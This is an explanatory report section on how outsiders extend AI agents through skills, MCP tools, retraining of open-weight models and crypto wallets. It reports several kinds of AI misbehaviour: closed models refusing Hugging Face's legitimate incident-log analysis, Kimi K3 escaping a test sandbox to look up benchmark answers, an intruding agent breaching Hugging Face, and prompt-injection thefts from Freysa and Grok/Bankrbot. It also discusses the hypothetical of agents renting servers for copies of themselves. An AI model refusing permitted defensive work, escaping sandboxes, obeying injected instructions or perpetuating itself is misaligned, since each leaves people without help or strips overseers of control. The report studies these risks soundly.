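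Skills move between models even more easily than tools, since most contain only text. Anthropic launched them in October 2025, and within weeks outsiders had published thousands and written software to load them into competing agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic did not make the format an open standard until December. By October 2026, people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms supported them, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). These appear to be raw totals, and the MCP listings show how much such totals can shrink.

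In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills for an early audit, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). The skills came from two markets, skills.rest and SkillsMP, neither of which required a security review. About a sixth of the listings led to code that its owners had deleted. The researchers removed these, along with duplicates, near-empty files and skills not written in English, which left 31,132.

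Liu and colleagues first ran two automatic scanners, one of which looked for risky code and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each suspicious skill in full and judged whether the problem was real. The system flagged 26.1% of the skills. To check its accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. In this sample, about 87% of the skills the system flagged did have a weakness, and it flagged about 83% of the skills that had one. Allowing for these errors, Liu and colleagues estimated that between 23% and 30% of all the skills had a weakness.

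Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for anything from stealing passwords to careless programming, so their figure doesn't mean that a quarter of skills were malicious. The most common weakness in a sample they examined more closely was a failure to specify which version of an outside software library to use, which is sloppy but ordinary. They also say that 5.2% of skills contained patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but they had assigned a severity to each pattern in advance, and nobody judged the intent behind each skill. Some were legitimate tools for testing security, which necessarily look dangerous. On the other hand, markets and users had probably removed some of the worst skills before the audit began.

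The audit's more lasting point is that a user approves a skill as a whole, usually without reading it, and the skill then runs with whatever access the agent has. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people think they have approved and what the skill can do. This gap exposes users to harm from both carelessly written and malicious skills.

### What the skill markets check now

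The best-documented changes since the audit are at other markets. In February 2026, ClawHub, where OpenClaw's users get their skills, began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). Its own scanner, ClawScan, reads a skill's files but does not run the skill, according to *Skillsmp Search*, one of ClawHub's published audit pages. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that these checks had failed to block. ClawHub deleted them and brought in Nvidia to help with screening.

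The web company Vercel has taken a more permissive approach with its directory, skills.sh. Three security firms, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills, and users see the results before installing them. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the directory hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results, but anyone with a direct link can still reach them after a warning. *About skills.sh* adds that Vercel excludes a skill entirely only if it fails every audit, so a skill that two of the three firms reject can stay.

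When a new third-party skill enters a customer's organisation, Anthropic has Claude read it and then pass it, attach a warning or block it. This has been the default since October 2026 for Enterprise customers who had not already chosen a setting. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* lists large exceptions: skills installed before scanning began, organisations that don't let Anthropic retain their data, and all MCP servers. People on cheaper plans don't get the scan.

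These are improvements on December 2025, when the two markets that Liu and colleagues studied didn't require any review. But the scans look for malicious or insecure skills, and a model developer would want to know more than that. Anthropic warns that its scan won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways "without being malicious". A well-written skill with no malicious purpose that teaches an agent to manage a company's servers would pass all of these checks, and it might let the agent do far more than the developer tested.

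### Who could coordinate

MCP's maintainers, who include engineers at Anthropic, look after the protocol itself. They provide conformance tests, which check that software follows the specification. McDaniel reports that they aim to assess critical security reports within two days and fix the problems within seven. They have also added a standard way for a server to pause and request a person's approval. However, a server can follow the specification and still offer a tool that deletes a database without requesting approval.

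The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, checks that publishers own the names they publish under, but its documentation leaves the scanning of server code to others. Its *Moderation Policy* says the registry will remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but explicitly allows servers with security vulnerabilities to stay. The policy's advice to users is to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", and the registry relies mainly on package libraries such as NPM and on other catalogues for further moderation. Programmers don't have to use the registry, and Stein estimates that in early 2026 it was about a tenth the size of Smithery, another catalogue.

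The Agentic AI Foundation has the widest membership. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. It took over MCP at the start and the skills standard in October 2026. It now has 305 members and ten projects, with contributions from members and others including Alibaba and Hugging Face. The foundation controls specifications and trademarks. *MCP Foundation 2026*, a blog post from the tool catalogue mcp.directory, says it "owns the protocol, not the ecosystem", and server developers keep their own code and licences.

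The foundation exists to stop any one company from redirecting a standard that its competitors depend on. This protects outsiders from a developer that wants to shut them out, but it also prevents Anthropic from tightening MCP on its own if it decides the protocol is unsafe. The foundation could perhaps use its trademarks to reserve the MCP name for servers that pass a security test. That would help with bad tools, but the test would examine only one server at a time. The full set of tools and skills comes together only in the scaffold of the person running the agent, so a check on combinations would have to happen there.

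## What changes when outsiders can retrain the model itself?

Adding tools or skills to an agent leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change those too. In Apollo Research's terms, new tools expand what a model can reach, while retraining can also expand its absolute capabilities. The developer's tests of the original model may then be weak evidence about the retrained one.

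### Why a developer cannot take weights back

The provider of a closed model can suspend an account, search its logs for misuse and replace the model on its own servers. A developer can do none of this with a downloaded model, because the person running it has no account with the developer and sends the developer no text to log. The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

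For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot released a successor in October, but anyone who had downloaded K3 could keep running it unchanged.

Size puts a practical limit on this freedom. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many users rent access to such models from a hosting company, which can keep logs and close accounts. But a customer who loses an account can take the same weights to another host. Small models don't need a host. In 2024, Nous Research, a group that retrains open models, released one that needs about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory when compressed, which many gaming PCs have.

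### Teaching a model to call tools

Retraining can turn a chat model into one that can run an agent. Such a model has to write tool calls in an exact format, because a misplaced bracket can make a call useless. Many early open-weight models had little or no training in writing these calls, so outsiders supplied it through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

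Nous Research's *Hermes 2 Pro Mistral 7B* includes a typical exchange in which the prompt describes a tool that looks up a company's financial data by stock symbol, and the user asks about Tesla. The model should respond with the tool's name and the symbol TSLA in a fixed layout. The scaffold then runs the lookup and returns the figures, and the model writes an answer in ordinary English.

Fine-tuning uses many such examples. For each one, the training program checks how probable the model considers the correct call, one token at a time, and adjusts the parameters to make it more probable. The quantity it reduces is

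L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the tool list and the user's request, and yₜ is the t-th token of the correct call. A token to which the model gives a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total, and one at 99% adds only 0.01. If the examples cover enough different tools, the model can also call tools that were not in the training data.

Nous Research reported that its model got about 90% of tool calls right in a test built with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. If errors are independent, an agent with that accuracy would complete a ten-call task without a mistake only about a third of the time. A correct call also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the Tesla example, the tool returned a market value of $611 billion but the model's answer gave $566 billion, though Nous may have combined two separate runs.

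The table gives the delay between the release of a base model and an outsider's version with new or better tool use.

| Base model | Outsider's version | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 | Hermes 2 Pro Mistral 7B, 11 March 2024 | 166 days |
| Llama 3 8B, 18 April 2024 | Hermes 2 Pro Llama 3 8B, 30 April 2024 | 12 days |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Perplexity Deep Research, February 2025 | Less than 6 weeks |
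| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | Cursor's Composer 2, 19 March 2026 | 51 days |

Nous Research's release list gives the first date for Hermes, and Featherless' *NousResearch/Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B* (2024) gives the second. Nous used the same kind of function-calling data for both models, which probably explains why the second model took only 12 days. Once an outsider has a good set of examples, it can reuse them on each new base model.

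In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) infer from public statements that the search company Perplexity built its research agent on DeepSeek R1. They don't know whether Perplexity retrained the model to browse or only put a scaffold around it.

### Retraining a model that already uses tools

Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5 to make long sequences of tool calls and to divide tasks among several agents (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). Cursor, which sells a programming tool with a built-in agent, then retrained the model.

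The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team first trained Kimi further on a large collection of text, mostly code. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to higher scores. The model worked in the same scaffold that Cursor's customers use, with equivalent tools for editing files, running shell commands and searching the web.

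The model made several attempts at each problem, and the training program compared their scores. In simplified form, the signal for attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average for the group. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the actions in the first two more likely and those in the last two less likely. A common version of the method also divides by the spread of the scores. Cursor left this step out because, when all the attempts are equally correct, it turns trivial differences in behaviour into a strong signal.

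Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Some problems appeared only during training, when the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using the command line for everything. Cursor added rewards to discourage such behaviour when it saw it. As the outsider running the training, Cursor was in the best position to notice and correct these problems.

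The effect on capability is harder to judge. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and Composer 1.5 scored 47.9. But comparing two Cursor products doesn't show what retraining added to Kimi. More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, during which Cursor tracked both the average success rate and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If training only made the model more likely to choose solutions it already knew, the average should rise while the chance of at least one success stays roughly flat. Both rose, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this to suggest that the model was learning new solutions.

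The model could also have been learning to find rare solutions. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts will turn up in fewer than 2% of batches of 16, but if training raises its frequency to one in ten, it will turn up in more than 80%. The difference may not matter much for safety, because testers who made 16 attempts with the original model would probably have missed the solution either way.

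Retraining therefore still matters, but its purpose has changed. In 2024 outsiders were teaching models the format of a tool call. By 2026 Cursor was training a model to fit its own scaffold and one kind of work. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company used the same recipe and Kimi weights for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Training a trillion-parameter model costs far more than connecting a model to an inbox, so fewer outsiders can do it.

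Customers may not know that a product's model was retrained from another company's. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not say that the model started from Kimi K2.5, so a customer who had read about a fault in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to look for it in Composer 2. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, had no complaint. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it described Cursor's access through Fireworks AI as "an authorized commercial partnership".

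### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Later training can also weaken the safety training a developer gave a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that a developer should test both the open-weight model it plans to release and the modified versions a malicious party might plausibly make.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software to make three versions of the larger gpt-oss model: one that almost never refused harmful requests, one trained to do as well as possible at biology, and one trained for hacking. OpenAI kept all three private.

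They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It did much better than the released model, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

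The hacking version hardly improved. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on a separate professional-level set, where any gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached "High", and the company released gpt-oss.

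Testing a deliberately harmful version is much more informative than counting how often the released version refuses. But "worst case" is too strong a description. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, their training sets were small and further pretraining might have produced larger gains. Seven months later, Cursor went further than OpenAI's imagined attacker in two of these respects, using further pretraining and a mature scaffold on an open model for ordinary commercial reasons.

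The hacking result is also dated, because newer models are much better at long tasks. About a year later, according to TechInformed, government testers judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models could already do. On most biology tests, some open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level even if no single step looks significant. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points above the best open model so far, the last will score thirty points above the starting level, though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

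### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing relevant material from its training data. This is meant to reduce the model's capability, whereas safety training mostly makes it less likely to help with an attack. If the removal works, an outsider has to teach the model the missing skill, which should be harder than training it to stop refusing.

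Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Its hacking ability rose along with its other abilities. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

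Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The new training added about 57 points, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, or one-sixth. The test may understate the filter's effect, because the unfiltered model was already near the maximum score. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But most of the new ability remained, most likely because finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, forming a hypothesis and testing it, which a model learns from ordinary programming.

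OpenAI had an even weaker result with biology. It roughly halved the amount of material from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's early training. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the material is much milder than removing it all, so neither case rules out the possibility that stricter filtering would work better. Together, they suggest that a developer who removes the obviously dangerous material and keeps a broadly capable model should expect a modest reduction in dangerous capability.

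Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. Maier reports that the company wanted to avoid pushing the limits of AI hacking ability through an open release, and that it ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides an outside check, reporting that the filtered model did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. This roughly matches the time lag Moonshot described.

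### The case for open weights

Not depending on a provider also helped Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in July 2026. After an autonomous agent broke into its systems, the security team had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the log to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

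The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The team used it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords in the log left the company.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued afterwards that defenders everywhere need powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) also quotes the analyst Shrenik Kothari, who would keep the safeguards and give vetted users more access. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted-access programme. This was too late for the first analysis. Vetted access can work if a company arranges it before an emergency, although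 the data would usually still go to the provider. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house, and adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The episode is also a reason not to let a few companies control access. The intruding agent ran on OpenAI's models, although Hugging Face did not know this when it began investigating. A victim that could use only OpenAI's models would have needed permission from the company responsible for the attack. But GLM-5.2 was just as available to attackers, and TechInformed reports that government testers considered it the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June.

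Independent researchers also benefit from open weights. AISI lists safety research among their advantages, along with private hosting and tailoring a model to a task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used the later GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in software and built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through the Firefox browser. Lambert (2026) cites this work in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to show that a flaw is only one part of an attack, since the attacker must still get someone to visit the page.

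Lambert, who has long defended open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a closed model known for its hacking ability, had leaked in April 2026. He noted that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. Lambert still largely holds his view and thinks open models give defenders some balance, but he now says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word.

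The disagreement depends partly on how quickly people can fix software. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The current gap is about how long defenders with early access to a closed model have to find and fix the flaws it can exploit before anyone can download a model that can exploit them too.

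## What happens when agents are given money and public accounts?

Giving an agent a wallet and a social media account takes no retraining, but it lets the agent pay strangers and ask them for money. Outsiders began trying this in 2024, mostly with cryptocurrency, because a program can use it without a bank's permission.

### What a wallet and an account add

A bank knows whose account it is running, can refuse a suspicious payment, and can sometimes get the money back. No such institution runs a cryptocurrency wallet, which consists of a public address and a private key, a long secret number. To pay someone, the holder of the key signs a short message stating the amount and the recipient. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public record of payments, check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. They don't check who or what produced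 the signature, and once they have recorded the payment, nobody can cancel it.

Programmers can buy or download most of what an agent needs to use a cryptocurrency wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes kits such as Coinbase's AgentKit, which lets an agent manage wallets and publish programs that run on a blockchain. Some wallets come with an agent built in, so the user only has to type an instruction.

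The model may not have access to the key that signs its transfers. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents, keeps keys inside its plugins, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025). When the model outputs a transfer request, the plugin signs the transfer. This makes the key harder to steal, but an attacker can still move funds by getting the model to output such a request.

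A public account gives an agent an audience, and some of those people may send it money. Without the account, an agent that earns nothing can spend only what its owner deposits. The account also lets any stranger send the model text, including some who will want the agent's money.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, which posts on X, was the first agent to become famous for its money. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to the philosopher Lazar (2024) in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen offered the agent a grant. The Daily Dot reports that it asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth roughly $50,000.

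In October, somebody created a token called GOAT, inspired by a joke religion in the bot's posts. The creator was still unidentified when Lazar wrote. An X user invited the bot to publish a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT tokens. On 20 October the price reached 52 cents, making the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth just over $1 million.

Ayrey had a great deal of control over this. He chose which posts the bot would answer and filtered out racist ones. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its money, but Lazar considers these attempts pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot was using its bitcoin wallet. GOAT's price nevertheless plummeted for a time when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. Buyers were apparently paying partly for the bot's independence, though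 its having a wallet was not evidence that it was independent.

### Who holds the key

Truth Terminal's owner made its payments. TrueNorth, a trading assistant, suggests trades and waits for the user to approve them. Other agents run in scaffolds that sign any transaction the model requests, though the owner can usually sign with the same key. All three arrangements look the same on a blockchain, because a signature doesn't show what prompted it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent projects that advertised AI for investing. Four had public wallet addresses, and even for those the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started each payment.

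Programmers from Nous Research and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, tried to give an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of its wallet and accounts. They ran its scaffold in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. According to Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, software inside this environment generated the wallet's private key. It also took over an email account and an X account by changing the passwords, removing the linked phone number and ending every other session. The processor then issued a signed certificate identifying the software, so that outsiders could check whether it matched the published code.

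This is much better evidence than an owner's promise, but the programmers openly described its limits. After seven days the software released the account passwords to them. They could unplug the machine at any time, and they had to trust an outside company, OpenRouter, to run the model faithfully. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains more generally that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but whoever runs the servers can still shut the agent down.

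### Four payments that went wrong

In each of the following cases, software sent the money without a person approving that payment.

| Agent | Date | Amount sent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | November 2024 | 13.19 ETH, about $47,000 | A contestant persuaded the model |
| AIXBT | 18 March 2025 | 55.5 ETH, about $106,000 | An intruder used the operator's dashboard |
| Lobstar Wilde | February 2026 | 52.4 million tokens, about $442,000 on paper | The agent made a mistake |
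| Grok and Bankrbot | 2026 | 3 billion tokens, about $150,000 | An attacker hid an instruction in Morse code |

Freysa was a game in which players paid to message an agent that controlled a prize and tried to persuade it to hand the prize over. The Decoder reports that each message cost $10 at first and eventually $4,500, and the fees added to the prize. The winner convinced the model that its function for releasing money was meant for receiving it, then offered a $100 donation. To accept the donation, the model called the function, which sent out the entire balance.

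It took 482 attempts by 195 players, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). An agent that resists 481 attempts sounds secure, but it needs to fail only once. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(loss) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 482 chance of emptying an agent's wallet, the chance of losing everything is 63% after 482 attempts and 98% after 2,000. Real players learn from their failures, so a public agent with a valuable wallet may fare worse.

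AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost money when an intruder got into its operator's control panel and queued two prompts telling it to transfer funds, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025). The agent's maintainer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", as quoted in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). If that account is right, training the model to resist trickery would not have helped, because the prompts came through a channel the agent was supposed to obey.

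The Grok theft depended on two agents: Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that gave Grok more permissions with Bankrbot. The attacker then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. Grok passed the decoded text to Bankrbot, which treated it as an instruction to pay. A developer testing Grok alone would have had little reason to worry about it decoding Morse, which is harmless in a chat window.

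Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the trading bot Lobstar Wilde and gave it a wallet on 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog. Two days later the bot posted that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars and had instead sent its entire holdings. Nobody had attacked the bot. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, for his uncle's medical treatment, and he received tokens worth nearly 1,400 times that amount on paper.

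The recipient gained less than the tokens' paper value. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent 53M LOBSTAR*, which uses blockchain data, puts the transfer at $441,788 but reports that he sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The cause is uncertain. Whale Alert cites observers who blamed a misplaced decimal point or a confusing interface. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance but left its wallet intact, so the agent mistook its entire holdings for a recent purchase. If so, the fault lay in the scaffold's memory, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

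### What buyers lost

These four payments come to about $745,000. People lost far more by buying tokens associated with agents.

ElizaOS, which grew out of a project called ai16z in October 2024, was at the centre of that market. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to connect agents to blockchain applications with little effort. It runs the usual agent loop, with wallet balances and prices added to the prompt, but an agent can trade only with an optional plugin. One ready-made agent combines a wallet and a public account to launch new tokens and run publicity campaigns for them.

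Yu and colleagues found that only three of the ten projects they studied actively traded pooled money. Five gave advice or simulated trades, and two followed passive strategies such as moving savings between interest-paying accounts. ElizaOS's own team told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Yu and colleagues work for crypto companies, so they had little reason to make the agents look worse than they were.

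They then examined 11 agent treasuries, the pools of money held in agents' names, and the 925,323 holders of the related tokens. The treasuries still had more than $30 million in paper gains, while the holders had a combined net loss of $191.7 million, or about $207 each on average. The top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, 81.4% of all gains, so the winners must have gained about $2.2 billion in total and the losers lost about $2.4 billion. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks.

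The holders' net loss is more than 250 times the sum of the four mistaken payments. The record so far is therefore mainly of people speculating on agents, with some theft and error on a comparatively small scale. It probably omits a good deal of uneventful use, since correct payments don't make the news. Giza, one of the passive projects, had 30,000 agents managing $6.9 million in November 2025, or about $230 each.

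### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where agents could post, comment and vote. Owners registered their agents, many of which ran in OpenClaw. The site supplied instruction files, including a skill and a heartbeat file. *Form Without Function* (2026) identifies these files as the source of every agent's basic behaviour there. Agents were soon posting about their own consciousness, the end of humanity and a religion based on crustaceans, and screenshots spread around the world.

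Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all of the site's code. On 31 January the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. A key to the database was visible in the website's code, which is normal for this kind of database as long as other settings restrict what the key can open. Moltbook had not set those restrictions. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

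The ability to change posts was more dangerous than the leak. An attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post, and thousands of agents would have read it, including some with access to their owners' inboxes and wallets. Wiz proved that posts could be changed by editing a live one.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Anyone could register more with a simple program or post as an "agent" without using a model.

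Researchers have since tried to work out how much of the content people steered. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts. Agents on a heartbeat timer checked the site every four hours or so, whereas a person might prompt an agent at any moment. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average:

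CoV = σ / μ

A perfectly regular account scores 0. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 (15.3%) as autonomous and those above 1 (54.8%) as human-influenced, and left the rest unclassified. Li traced four of six viral themes to accounts with signs of human involvement and none to a clearly autonomous account.

The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its long-run score is √(1 − p), which falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71 and is left unclassified. Scores well above 1 need another explanation, such as a person's prompting, a changed schedule or a computer that someone switches off at night.

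Li's one good independent check comes from the breach, after which Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, far above their usual share. This suggests that they had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is independent either, since its owner can write detailed instructions once and leave the timer running. *When Agents Talk* (2026) warns that an owner can instruct an agent to promote spam or manipulation during its routine visits. It also reports that people bypassed the site's agent verification to run high-volume spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

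Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days and found that 62.8% were commands connected with creating or claiming crypto tokens, rather than conversation. A typical one was a line of code claiming 100 units of a token called CLAW. Outside programmers had invented the system, and owners set up their agents to take part. The commands made up 96% of posts on the busiest day, 9 February. By March, ordinary posts were about as common as the commands.

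People also seem to have supplied much of the variety in those ordinary posts. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 active agents until June. Over the weeks, each agent's posts tended to become more repetitive and slightly more like other agents' posts. The researchers also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the more original agents tended to give them unusual material from their own lives and interests, and to change it when the posts became stale. The study can't prove that this caused the originality, but it is consistent with most agents depending on people for direction, even when nobody dictated individual posts.

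### Spending limits and the UK trial

A simple rule would have stopped the Lobstar Wilde transfer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that an agent's operator register a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients. The scaffold records each payment, and a program checks it against the registered limits. The same check applies whether the agent made a mistake or was tricked, so it covers both Lobstar Wilde and Bankrbot. It relies on the scaffold to record payments correctly. The scaffold would also have to run the check before signing a payment to prevent a loss, rather than only help decide afterwards who should bear it.

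A limit of $500 per payment would have let Lobstar Wilde send the stranger his $320 and kept any accidental payment to $500 at most. But an attacker who controlled the agent could still have taken the same $442,000 in 884 payments, so the operator would also need a daily limit.

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate. The mandate covers either an exact purchase or, if the agent will buy something later on its own, conditions such as a maximum price. A shop can then check what the user authorised. These limits protect only people whose agents pay through the protocol, and an outsider who gives an agent a private key can bypass the protocol.

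The UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England have tried monitoring public MCP servers for such tools, using Stein's method. The number of servers that could make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools were not obviously growing faster than the rest. Stein also saw a trend towards tools for paying directly in cryptocurrency, which worries regulators because they have less oversight of it and payments are harder to reverse.

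Stein suggests that a regulator use the count to decide which companies to interview or ask for data. The count doesn't measure how much money agents move, and like Stein's other counts, it misses private tools and anything an agent pays for through a web browser. Stein proposes next measuring agents' share of all transactions and tracking signs that many agents are making the same trades at once. Stein would also consider requiring a person to confirm large transfers.

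### Paying for their own computing

An agent that could pay for its own servers might keep running after its owner stopped paying for them. *Crypto's final use case*, a Blockworks newsletter article about Moltbook, raises this as a hypothetical. According to the article, many computers running OpenClaw already hold keys to crypto wallets, which an agent could use to rent servers for spare copies of itself.

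Outsiders have separately demonstrated some of what an agent would need to rent a server and move itself there. Truth Terminal attracted donations and asked for computing equipment, but a person had to buy it. TEE_HEE had sole control of a wallet key, but it ran on a machine that its makers supplied and could unplug. No account of these agents describes one making such a move.

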